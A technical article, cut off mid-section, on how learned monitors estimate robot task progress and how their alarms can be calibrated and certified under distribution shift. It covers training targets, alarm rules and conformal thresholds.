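# Certifying learned monitors of robot task progress under distribution shift

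## What a task-progress monitor does and what it means to certify one

A task-progress monitor is a learned model that runs beside a robot's controller, estimates how far the current task has progressed, and raises an alarm when progress stops. Robots that learn their movements from examples need one because they can fail even when their hardware works. The arm hovers or repeats a motion, and no error code appears. Certifying a monitor means that an independent body states, based on evidence, that it does a defined job well enough in a defined use. This is hard because a learned model's accuracy holds only in conditions like those its data came from, and kitchens and warehouses differ from one another in ways nobody listed beforehand.

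### A drawer, a bowl and a stall

Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen has to open a drawer and then place a bowl on a plate. The arm runs a policy, a learned controller that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. Some policies cover a single skill, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and covers many skills. The arm opens the drawer without trouble. But every demonstration of bowl-placing in the policy's training data began with the drawer closed. With the open drawer in view, the arm reaches towards the bowl, slows and stops.

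The example comes from *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which chained household skills in a simulator, three at a time, with a separate policy for each skill. It focused on the ten chains that the policies completed at most 30% of the time. In these chains, the first skill succeeded in 88.5% of attempts, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6% (20 attempts per chain with each of five random seeds). The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when each started from its usual scene, so the loss came from the chaining. In a further run of 100 attempts, resetting only the arm's posture at the moment of the alarm raised full-chain success from 9.8% to 13.2%, which is within the noise. Restoring the whole scene, including the drawer and stray objects, raised it to 51.8%, so the changed scene caused much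 of the loss.

A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or time limit. During a rollout, the monitor produces a stream of scores. In one simulated run that Wagh and colleagues show, the score was 0.48 while the arm was reaching and 0.70 when it stalled. The alarm went off because the score had stopped rising, even though it was higher than before. The alarm started a recovery in which another learned policy reset the scene and the score dropped to 0.00, as at the start of a task. The bowl-placing policy then tried again, and the score reached 0.99 by the end. A recovery can also be simpler, such as a plain retry or a call for human help.

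Monitors differ in what they take as input. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) compute the score from a VLA's internal activations, which the policy produces anyway. The monitor in *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses only the task instruction and camera images, so it also works with controllers whose internals it can't access. In *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, each physical skill has a written contract that lists its preconditions, success condition and failure conditions. The monitor periodically classifies the skill as in progress, successful or failed. If the skill has failed, the system interrupts it and starts the recovery.

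### Counting the errors

Bhardwaj and colleagues give the alarm a compact definition. Let $s(\tau_t)$ be a score computed from everything observed up to time $t$, larger the less the rollout resembles a success. For a progress monitor it can be the lag behind the usual pace. The alarm time is the first moment at which the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t : s(\tau_t) > \delta\},$$

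with $T_\delta = \infty$ if that never happens. Write $H$ for the time limit, $Y=1$ for a rollout that succeeds and $Y=0$ for one that fails. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, $P(T_\delta \le H \mid Y=1)$. The missed-detection rate is the share of failed rollouts with no alarm, $P(T_\delta > H \mid Y=0)$, plus those in which the alarm comes too late to be of use.

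Researchers count late alarms differently. In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) counts an alarm at any point in a failed rollout as a detection and reports the detection time separately. Bhardwaj and colleagues average the detection time over only the failures that the monitor caught, so a short average means little without the missed-detection rate.

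Neither rate measures the share of alarms that are false, which is what an operator notices. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a missed-detection rate of 20%. Over 1,000 attempts, it would raise 400 true alarms and 50 false ones if the policy fails half the time, but 8 true alarms and 99 false ones if the policy fails 1% of the time. A policy good enough to sell would be closer to the second case, but test sets tend to resemble the first. For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues used 600 simulated rollouts, half of them failures.

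Many papers report a single number, the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores as more alarming than a randomly chosen success; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The value depends on what one ranks. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran one version of SAFE, an earlier failure detector, on those 600 rollouts for comparison, its AUROC was 0.923 for whole episodes and 0.851 for single moments. A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a badly chosen threshold.

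Wagh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.903 for their monitor in simulation. Over 45 trials on a real arm, the AUROC was 0.625 for new episodes with familiar objects and 0.672 with unseen objects, and neither value was distinguishable from chance. With the alarm setting they used on the arm, the monitor caught half of the failures and raised a false alarm in 26% of the successes.

### What can differ in a new place

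Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which the training and calibration data were collected and those in which the monitor runs. The calibration data are the held-out rollouts used to set the monitor's threshold. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that roboticists have no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution", and borrow three terms from statistics. With $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct answer, covariate shift means that $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, as when a delivery drone's vision model is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Label shift means that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. Concept shift means that the underlying process changes, as when wear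 in a drone's actuators makes a learned model of its motion wrong.

If the policy fails more often in the new kitchen, but successes and failures each look as they did before, the change is pure label shift. The monitor's two error rates and AUROC stay the same, because each is conditional on whether the task succeeded. Only the proportion of alarms that are false changes. The other types of shift can change the error rates.

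For practical purposes a list of concrete changes helps more. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, name 22 ways in which a manipulation task can vary, and sort them by whether the change affects the image, the instruction or the movement that an expert would make. Their list covers policies, one change at a time, on short tasks. A monitor also has to cope with what the robot did a minute earlier and with failures of a new sort. In the kitchen, the main kinds look like this:

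- The appearance changes. Evening light falls across the worktop, or the worktop has another colour. The right movement is the same as before.
- The objects or the layout change. The bowl is wider than any in the demonstrations, or it stands behind a kettle, and the arm has to move differently.
- The robot's own earlier actions change the scene. This is the open drawer.
- The task fails in a new way. The engineers set the threshold on rollouts in which the arm froze. Now the bowl slips out of the gripper and the arm completes the placing motion with nothing in its grasp.
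- The sensors change. Someone knocks the camera a few degrees to the side, or a monitor fitted to simulated images runs on a real camera.

In *BOSS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call a change like the open drawer an observation space shift. Such a change is irrelevant to whether the next skill can be done, but it is visible in the image and disrupts the policy. In their simplest test, they made one such change to each of 44 single-skill tasks. Success fell on average by 67%, 35% and 34% for three policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, and by 54% for OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. Adding a larger and more varied set of demonstrations did not solve the problem.

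Distribution shift can affect a policy and its monitor differently. An open drawer can block the arm while the monitor still detects the stall correctly, which is the case that makes a monitor worth having. A worktop of a new colour can instead leave the policy working well but cause the monitor to interrupt it. A result about how well a policy generalises therefore doesn't establish how well its monitor does.

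### A failed task and an injured person

Agia divides the failures of learned policies into two groups. In erratic failures, the policy's successive plans conflict, and the arm may collide with its surroundings. In progress failures, the plans are consistent but the arm stalls or drifts off course. He wants a monitor to catch erratic failures quickly, but thinks a stall does not need immediate intervention. That priority is sensible for robot reliability, but the two groups classify failures of the task, not whether a person is in danger.

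| | Nobody in danger | Somebody in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Task advancing** | The arm carries the bowl to the plate in an empty kitchen. No alarm, correctly. | The arm carries the bowl to the plate and a child's head is in the way. The score rises; no alarm. |
| **Task stalled or failed** | The arm hovers in front of the open drawer. Alarm. | The arm has stalled because it is pressing someone's hand against the drawer. Alarm, the same one as for a harmless stall. |

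A progress score distinguishes the rows of the table but not the columns. The top right cell concerns a safety engineer most, and a more accurate monitor would not help there. Even a monitor with an AUROC of 1 would raise no alarm, because the task is going well. Robots that work near people need other protection for that case, such as limits on speed and force or sensors that detect a person.

In the bottom right cell, the alarm does come, but only after the stall has lasted long enough to be detected, and it gives no information about the hand. The response to the alarm may even be wrong, because a stall usually triggers a recovery, which sets the arm moving again.

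Monitoring progress can still bear on safety. If a robot's task is to shut a leaking gas valve, a stall leaves people exposed and the alarm protects them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets the safety rules for machinery, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. By that definition, the same model can be a safety function in one machine but not in another. In the kitchen, the alarm is a convenience that saves time. But if the designer leaves out a guard because the alarm is supposed to stop the arm, people's safety depends on the monitor, even though the model is unchanged.

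### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers use "verification" and "validation" loosely, but ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two international standards organisations publish for testing and inspection, distinguishes them. Verification confirms that a claim about something that has already happened is true, for instance that the alarm sounded in 12 of 150 successful rollouts in the test kitchen. Validation confirms that a claim about a specific intended use is plausible, for instance that the false-alarm rate will stay below 10% in the customer's kitchen. Even a perfect record in the test kitchen leaves the second claim open, because distribution shift between the two kitchens can change the false-alarm rate.

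Certification is a statement by a third party that a product meets specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in the product as a user. The same statement from the manufacturer is a declaration. Accreditation attests that the certifying body is competent and impartial. A certificate has a stated scope, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. Repeated assessment, called surveillance in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, keeps the certificate valid. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

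Certification presupposes a written requirement that is specific enough to test. "The monitor detects stalls" is too vague, but a laboratory can test whether, on a given arm with a given camera mounting and a given list of tasks, an alarm follows a stall within two seconds in at least 99 cases out of 100. The ISO/IEC vocabulary would allow a certificate for almost any object, including a design or a data set. But a requirement about injury makes sense only for a function in a machine at work, so a useful certificate covers the monitor's function in a stated use and would not extend to the same model on another arm with another camera.

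Who issues the certificate depends on the law and on the monitor's function. In the European Union, manufacturers themselves use the CE marking to indicate that a machine conforms. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* sets out six higher-risk categories for which third-party assessment is compulsory. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The regulation does not define that phrase, and Intertek (2025), a testing company, considers it unsettled whether the phrase covers a model that learned before delivery and no longer changes. Most learned models in use are of this kind. The new rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a manufacturer of safety equipment.

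Certifying the kitchen monitor requires answering three questions. The first is whether its score measures the state of the bowl or something that usually accompanies success, such as the look of an arm completing its motion. The second is whether the accuracy measured in one kitchen holds in another. The third is what evidence a certifier would accept, and about which function.

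## How a learned model estimates progress

A score may reflect the state of the bowl or only the look of a moving arm, depending first on the training labels. No sensor measures task progress, so developers have to construct those labels, usually starting from elapsed time.

### Training targets

Take a successful demonstration with $T$ images, numbered from 0 to $T-1$. Normalised time gives image $t$ the label

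$$y_t = \frac{t}{T-1},$$

which is 0 for the first image and 1 for the last. Nobody has to annotate anything. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, defined progress in expert demonstrations in essentially this way, and the monitor of Wagh and colleagues uses the same target. From each image the model outputs a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and training reduces the binary cross-entropy

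$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big].$$

This loss is smallest when $p_t$ equals the average label of all training images that the model cannot distinguish from the current one. A score of 0.7 therefore means that similar images came, on average, 70% of the way through the successful demonstrations. Because the loss has no term for the bowl, a model can reach a low loss from the arm's posture alone if posture indicates the time well enough.

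A ranking loss uses only the order of the images in a demonstration and ignores their exact times. For images $i<j$ from the same demonstration, with raw scores $z_i$ and $z_j$, a common form is $\log(1+e^{-(z_j-z_i)})$, which is large when the earlier image has the higher score. Wagh and colleagues use a loss of this type together with normalised time.

Both of these losses use only successes. An arm hovering over a bowl looks much like an arm about to grasp it, so training only on successes doesn't teach a model to give the hovering arm a low score. Wagh and colleagues therefore also train the model to score the last images from periods in which a skill failed below images from successes. They need to know which attempts failed, but they don't have to annotate each image. This training can only cover the kinds of failure that occurred during data collection.

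Labelled phases address a different weakness, which is that normalised time depends on pace. Suppose a robot flattens a T-shirt and then folds it, and folding always takes 40 seconds. If flattening takes 10 seconds, the flat shirt appears at 10/50 and gets the label 0.2. If the shirt starts out crumpled and flattening takes 160 seconds, the same flat shirt appears at 160/200 and gets 0.8. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, describe label noise of exactly this size in shirt folding. Their remedy is to have people mark where each phase starts and ends. Let phase $k$ take up $n_{k}^{(m)}$ of the $N^{(m)}$ images in demonstration $m$. Its average share $a_k$ over all $M$ demonstrations is

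$$a_k = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{n_k^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} + \dots + \frac{n_k^{(M)}}{N^{(M)}}\right),$$

and an image at time $t$ in phase $k$, which runs from $s_k$ to $e_k$, gets the label

$$y_t = (a_1 + \dots + a_{k-1}) + a_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}.$$

In the example, flattening takes up half of a demonstration on average, so the flat shirt gets a progress value of 0.5 in both demonstrations. The extra annotation improved accuracy. Chen and colleagues' model correctly sorted 35 of 36 rollouts of real policies into three outcome classes, while ReWiND, a model of matched size that learns from normalised time, sorted 27 correctly.

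### A usual run, a slow run and a stall

Suppose placing the bowl takes 10 seconds in every demonstration, and the camera records one image per second. Then $T=11$ and the label rises by 0.1 per second. Suppose also that the trained model recognises every stage perfectly. The table gives its score for a run at the usual pace, one at half that pace, and one in which the arm freezes after 4 seconds.

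| Seconds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual success** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | finished |
| **Slow success** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Stall** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At 6 seconds the stalled run has a higher score than the slow success, and at 8 seconds their scores are equal, so no limit on the score could separate them at that point. The change over the previous 4 seconds does separate them, since it is 0.2 for the slow run and 0 for the stalled one. This is why Wagh and colleagues used the slope in simulation. On the real arm they used a simpler rule, which raised an alarm if the highest score so far was below 0.45 at a deadline partway through the skill. With a deadline at 8 seconds, that rule would also interrupt the slow success.

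The slope can also be misleading. If the slow run pauses for 4 seconds while the gripper lines up with the bowl, its curve is as flat during the pause as a stalled run's. Real scores also fluctuate, which makes a slow rise harder to distinguish from no rise. Setting the thresholds means choosing how long to wait and how flat a curve must be to count as a stall.

### A small network on top of a frozen one

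The monitor of Wagh and colleagues is the simplest of the recent designs. DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, converts an image of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of numerical features. A small network of about a million parameters (a "head") computes the progress score from these features and the identity of the current task. The encoder is frozen, so training changes only the head's weights, using the normalised-time, ranking and contrast losses together. The monitor processes an image in 6.1 milliseconds, easily fast enough for a robot that receives 20 commands per second.

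The choice of encoder made a large difference. The AUROC of 0.903 in simulation came from the middle-sized version of DINOv3. The small version reached 0.739 and the large one 0.741, while an earlier monitor built on a video encoder reached 0.782. It is odd that the large version did so much worse than the middle-sized one, and this suggests that the 0.903 depends partly on the details of the fit.

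### Reward models for many robots

Other teams train one large model for many robots and tasks. They usually build it as a reward model, which scores a robot's behaviour so that a policy can improve by trial and error, but a monitor can use the same score. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. They started from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that takes images and text as input and outputs text.

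Robometer divides the progress range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and gives each a probability, so it can represent "either 0.2 or 0.8" for the flat shirt. In use, however, the progress estimate is the average of the bins weighted by their probabilities, which would again be 0.5. Robometer also outputs the probability that the task is complete.

In training, the model also compares pairs of videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Liang and colleagues build the pairs in three ways:

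- They pair a success with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task. The failure needs no progress label, which matters because nobody can say exactly how far a botched attempt had got.
- They pair videos of two different tasks under one instruction. The video of the wrong task gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- They play part of a success backwards, so that the bowl leaves the plate again, and let the progress labels fall accordingly.

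They cut every video to eight images, so that its length gives no clue to the answer.

These comparisons mattered more for failures than for successes. Liang and colleagues trained three versions on simulated tasks and tested them on others. The version trained on progress alone, with 1,709 successful demonstrations, produced scores that had a 0.96 correlation with time on successes, but its final score averaged only 0.11 higher for successes than for failures. Adding comparisons raised that gap to 0.22, and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.46, while the correlation on successes ended at 0.98. A score that rises smoothly on successful runs is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect failures.

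### Phases and failures as separate outputs

*RoboMonitor* estimates progress and failure separately. Its model outputs the current phase (such as pick, handover or place) rather than a fraction of the task completed, along with the probability that the task has failed and the probability that it is complete.

Training has two stages. The first uses 25 hours of recordings from 12 tasks and two kinds of robot, without monitoring labels. The model learns to predict the features of a later image from recent camera images, the robot's state and its next commands. It also learns to infer the commands from the change between two moments, and to fill in the features of masked parts of the current image. This training is meant to produce a visual representation that captures what the robot's actions change. Only this stage uses the robot's state and commands.

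The second stage uses a small set of recordings in which people have labelled phase, failure and completion. The model receives images of eight successive moments from two or three cameras and makes a prediction at each one from only the images up to that moment. Two extra losses make the predictions steadier. One penalises jumps in the phase probabilities between neighbouring moments, and the other penalises disagreement between overlapping windows about the same moment. A plain Qwen3-VL, trained without these losses and with labels only for the last moment, wrongly switched phase between 15.2% of pairs of neighbouring moments. The full procedure reduced this to 5.0%.

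The test set held 66 episodes from four tasks, and all four tasks also appeared in the labelled training data. The measure for failures is average precision. It is computed by ranking all test windows from highest to lowest predicted probability of failure, finding the share of true failures among the windows ranked at or above each true failure, and averaging those shares. A random ranking would score about the share of test windows that are failures. Each figure below is a mean over two training runs.

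| Model | Labelled episodes | Phase accuracy | Average precision, completion | Average precision, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 52 | 93.1% | 87.6% | 45.9% |
| Robometer, same fine-tuning | 52 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, same fine-tuning | 52 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 46.4% |
| RoboMonitor | 100 | 93.6% | 92.3% | 72.0% |
| Robometer, same fine-tuning | 100 | 91.7% | 91.0% | 67.7% |
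| Qwen3-VL, same fine-tuning | 100 | 91.2% | 84.8% | 61.0% |

At 52 episodes, the model that was best at recognising phases was the worst of the three at ranking failures, though only by half a point. With 100 episodes, RoboMonitor's phase accuracy rose by half a percentage point, while its average precision on failures rose by 26 points. A model can therefore estimate progress well and still detect failures poorly. This is probably because each labelled episode contains many examples of each phase but few or none of a failure, and failures differ more from one another. Robometer ranked failures best at 52 episodes, which fits this explanation because its earlier training had included failed attempts. With only 66 test episodes, differences of a few points between models mean little, but a change of 26 points is hard to attribute to chance.

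### Asking a vision-language model

A general vision-language model can also estimate progress without any training on robots. In Generative Value Learning, a method by Ma and colleagues, the model receives a task description and up to 30 images from a recording, and outputs a completion percentage for each image in turn. When the images were in their natural order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages whether the video was good or bad. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled the images so that the model had to judge each one by its content. They kept the first image as an anchor because many recordings would look just as plausible played backwards.

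Trained models have since outperformed Generative Value Learning. On 976 recordings from places absent from the training data, Liang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 between score and time for Generative Value Learning, run with GPT-5 mini, and 0.94 for Robometer. The gap was smaller for detecting stalls, where Wagh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.718 for Generative Value Learning and 0.746 for Robometer, compared with 0.782 for their own earlier monitor under the same protocol. Their final figure of 0.903 doesn't come from that comparison.

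Sentinel, the monitoring system in Agia's thesis, prompts a model to output "ok" or "failure" instead of a percentage. The prompt contains about one image per second, a detailed description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model first writes questions about how the robot and the objects moved, then answers them, and then considers whether the remaining time is enough before giving its verdict. The time limit helps to distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one, but it also makes the verdict depend on an assumed pace.

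Video was essential in a simulated box-closing task, where GPT-4o classified every successful run as a failure when given a single image. With video, it raised no alarm in 91% of the successes and detected 77% of the failures. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, with 10 successes and 10 failures, it detected 9 failures and raised no false alarms. Agia queried the 2024 model only twice per attempt in these experiments. Its replies took 14 seconds on average, which is tolerable when a robot has stalled but far too slow when its arm is about to hit something.

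### Signals that do not measure progress

Several detectors use other signals altogether, and each responds to different failures.

| Signal | Rises when | Detects best | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lack of progress** | the score stays flat or falls behind | stalls, drifting off course | fast errors, failures that look like success |
| **Input novelty** | images differ from the training images | unfamiliar scenes | successes in new scenes, failures in familiar ones |
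| **Inconsistent actions** | successive plans conflict | erratic movement | steady stalls, tasks with several good solutions |
| **Internal activations** | the policy's internal state resembles earlier failures | failures like those on record | new kinds of failure, policies with closed internals |
| **Prediction surprise** | the next image differs from the predicted one | sudden events, such as a dropped bowl | stalls |

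Input novelty is the easiest signal to misread, because an unfamiliar scene does not mean the policy will fail. When Agia changed the proportions of the box in the simulated task, the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts, but all three novelty detectors raised an alarm in every one of those successes.

Many policies plan several movements ahead and replan before carrying them all out, so successive plans overlap in time. Agia's method STAC measures inconsistent actions by sampling many plans at each step, measuring how far they differ from the previous step's plans over the overlap, and adding up the differences. In the box-closing task, one version detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 94% of the successes. But a stuck policy that repeats the same useless plan is consistent, and STAC detected only 44% of failures in tests made up mainly of progress failures. Together with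 the video questions, it detected 93%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that STAC also struggled in tasks where the policy had several good ways to proceed, because a harmless change of plan looks inconsistent too. *ActProbe* (2026) combines the disagreement between successive plans with the size of the planned movements, and reports alarms before a failure becomes visible.

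Internal activations can also give early warning of failure. On a real stove task, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) detected 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its AUROC was 0.84, with a wide interval from 0.64 to 1.00. Activations can also carry information about task progress, as in the probes of Bhardwaj and colleagues.

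Prediction surprise seems at first like a natural way to detect trouble. A model predicts the next image, and the surprise is the distance between prediction and reality:

$$u_t = \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert.$$

When an arm stalls, however, the next image is almost the same as the current one, so a prediction of no change is nearly right and $u_t$ falls towards zero. An arm moving normally is harder to predict and produces more surprise. Wagh and colleagues accordingly measured an AUROC below 0.5 at the transitions between skills, which means that failures tended to get lower surprise scores than successes. Reversing the sign of the score would be unsafe, because the monitor would then raise an alarm at every harmless pause and treat the high surprise from a dropped bowl as a sign that the task was going well.

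### Where the score breaks by construction

Some errors in a progress score come from how the score is defined, so better training on the same labels and images will not remove them. Pace is one source of these errors. Phase labels make the boundaries between phases consistent, but within a phase the label still increases with elapsed time. If a person pauses halfway through flattening the shirt, the label keeps rising even though the images are identical.

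The order of the steps also matters. Storing something in a drawer means opening the drawer, putting the object in and closing it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLongR*, point out that closing an empty drawer produces an image that looks like success. Only a model with a memory of the earlier steps can give it a low score. They add such a memory and train it on demonstrations with two segments swapped, in which every image from the first displaced one onwards gets the label 0. They acknowledge that this is a problem for tasks that allow several orders. If all demonstrations of laying a table put the plate down before the fork, the swapped versions teach the model to give a score of 0 for starting with the fork. A robot that goes back to repair a mistake also departs from the usual order, so it can lose its score even when the repair is correct. *RoboMonitor* has a related limit,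 because it assigns one phase to the whole robot and so can't represent two arms working on different subtasks.

A model that works from one image at a time cannot track progress through repeated motions. If a robot wipes a table with five identical strokes, an image taken a fraction $u$ of the way through a stroke has the label $(k+u)/5$, where $k$ is the number of strokes already completed. Images from the same point in different strokes look alike, so the model learns their average label, $(2+u)/5$. Its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 during each stroke and then drops back, with no net rise over the whole job. A monitor that expects a rising score would therefore interrupt a robot that is wiping correctly. Using several images per prediction helps. In a test of Robometer on 100 real attempts at seven tasks, the F1 score, which combines false positives and false negatives and is at most 1,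 was 0.90 for stirring a pot and 0.81 on average. But eight images spread over a long job can still miss the one event that mattered, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

Finally, some failures do not show in the images. In the real-arm trials of Wagh and colleagues, the monitor had only an external camera, which often missed a failed grasp or a dropped object but showed the complete placing motion. A score trained on the timing of such motions can therefore be high even though the task failed. Robometer's input likewise lacks contact forces and grip firmness until their effects become visible. The width of the gripper opening might have revealed that the fingers had closed on nothing, but Wagh and colleagues did not record it. They propose adding wrist cameras and gripper sensors next, but have not yet tested them with the monitor on the real arm.

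## Turning the progress score into an alarm with a stated error rate

Progress scores are of little use to an operator until a rule turns them into an alarm. The rule's settings, such as how flat the score must be and for how long, determine how often the alarm is wrong. Developers often choose these settings by trial and error, but to state an error rate in advance, they have to derive at least one of them from recorded rollouts.

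### Rules for raising an alarm

In simulation, the monitor of Wagh and colleagues measures the slope of the score over the last eight samples and raises an alarm when the slope is too flat for three samples in a row. It samples the score at every third step of a controller that runs at 20 steps per second, so eight samples cover about one second. Requiring three flat samples in a row keeps a single bad image from interrupting the robot. If noise made 5% of samples look flat, and these errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 samples. But neighbouring windows share seven of their eight samples, so the errors cluster and runs of three are more common than that.

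*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which presents the FIPER detector, compared alarm rules that use scores from different lengths of time, on three simulated and two real tasks. Rules that used only the latest score raised false alarms in most successful rollouts, and their alarms came only slightly earlier than those of rules that added up the scores in a sliding window. When a rule added up all scores since the start, failed rollouts reached higher totals simply because they last longer, and the alarm came late.

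On the real arm, Wagh and colleagues used a simpler rule, which raises an alarm if the score has not reached a minimum by a deadline. The rule is applied only once, so no alarm follows if the bowl slips out of the gripper after the deadline. A single score that is wrongly high before the deadline also suppresses the alarm.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models*, combine a short-term and a long-term test in a recovery system named FARE. The policy works in chunks, which are short batches of movements. After each chunk, a separate progress model compares the images from before and after, and outputs a change $d_t$ between −1 and 1. FARE adds these changes up to a total $P_t$ that starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 1:

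$$P_t = \begin{cases} P_{t-1} + (1-P_{t-1})\,d_t & \text{if } d_t \ge 0,\\ P_{t-1} + P_{t-1}\,d_t & \text{if } d_t < 0.\end{cases}$$

The short-term test fires after two chunks in a row with a change of 0.03 or less. The long-term test fires after three chunks in a row in which the total has not risen more than 0.03 above its previous peak. Either test alone is enough to raise the alarm.

Suppose the total has reached 0.44 when the arm starts to rock back and forth in front of the open drawer, with changes of +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05. The short-term test does not fire because no two low changes occur in a row. The total moves to 0.468, 0.445 and 0.472, which never exceeds the previous peak by more than 0.03, so the long-term test fires after the third chunk.

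The long-term test has a flaw near the end of a task. Once the total has passed 0.97, it cannot rise by another 0.03, so the test will fire within three chunks unless the task finishes first. This does little harm in FARE, because the options it then compares include carrying on as before. A monitor whose alarm stopped the robot would need different settings.

FARE also delays its intervention if an arm moved while its gripper was opening or closing during the last chunk, since an interruption could spoil a good grasp. Selective triggering seems to matter. When Li and colleagues removed the trigger and let the system consider a recovery at every chunk, success in simulation fell from 93.2% to 91.0%, slightly below the 91.5% the policy achieved without recovery. But they chose the values 0.03, two and three by hand, and the method does not predict how often the tests will fire during a successful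 rollout.

### Setting the threshold from successful rollouts

Conformal prediction uses calibration data to set an alarm threshold that puts an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. Most robot monitors that use conformal prediction build on the split version, which keeps the calibration rollouts separate from the training data.

The method works on the alarm score $s(\tau_t)$, which for a slope rule can be the negative slope. A condition such as "three samples in a row" fits in as well: take the smallest of the last three values as the score, since it exceeds a threshold only if all three do. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe the exact procedure for a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$:

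1. Collect $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. For each rollout $i$, find the maximum score $M_i = \max_t s(\tau_t^{i})$. A rollout has an alarm at some point exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold.
3. Sort the maxima from smallest to largest, $M_{(1)} \le \dots \le M_{(n)}$.
4. Compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use $M_{(k)}$ as the threshold. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite.

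To see why this works, consider the next successful rollout, with maximum $M_{n+1}$. If the old and new rollouts are exchangeable, the new maximum is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the joint ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks above place $k$, so with continuous scores

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The argument depends entirely on exchangeability, which a change of kitchen can destroy.

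With $n=50$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the calculation gives $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, so $k=49$. The threshold is the second-highest of the 50 maxima, and the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%.

Small calibration sets cannot support a strict target. For $\alpha = 0.05$, $k \le n$ only if $n \ge 19$. With 18 successful rollouts, $19 \times 0.95 = 18.05$ rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th value. The threshold is then infinite, so the monitor satisfies the bound but never raises an alarm, even when the robot fails. A 1% target needs at least 99 successful rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 in each calibration set of their real-robot experiments, so no finite threshold existed for targets below about 7%.

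### What the 5% refers to

The bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. The threshold from any particular set has its own true false-alarm rate, which can be above or below 5%.

Let $q$ be the score that the maxima of exactly 5% of all successful rollouts exceed. The true rate is above 5% if the threshold lies below $q$. In the example, the threshold is the second-highest of 50 maxima, so it lies below $q$ if at most one of the 50 is above $q$. For continuous scores and independent rollouts, the probability of this is

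$$0.95^{50} + 50 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{49} \approx 0.077 + 0.202 = 0.279.$$

If 100 companies calibrated the same monitor in identical kitchens, each with 50 successes of its own, about 28 would end up with an actual false-alarm rate above 5%, including about three with a rate above 10%. No company could tell from its calibration set alone whether it was one of the 28.

Podolinsky and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied this rule in 14 simulated runs and tested it on new episodes of the same tasks. With a 10% target, the false-alarm rate averaged 9.3%, but it met the target in only 8 of the 14 runs. They describe this as a false sense of safety, but it is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average. Part of the variation between runs arises because the test sets were no larger than the calibration sets.

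A developer who wants more confidence in a particular threshold can set it higher. Using the highest of the 50 maxima instead of the second-highest lowers the probability of a true rate above 5% from 28% to 7.7%, but the monitor will miss more failures.

### Thresholds that change during a rollout

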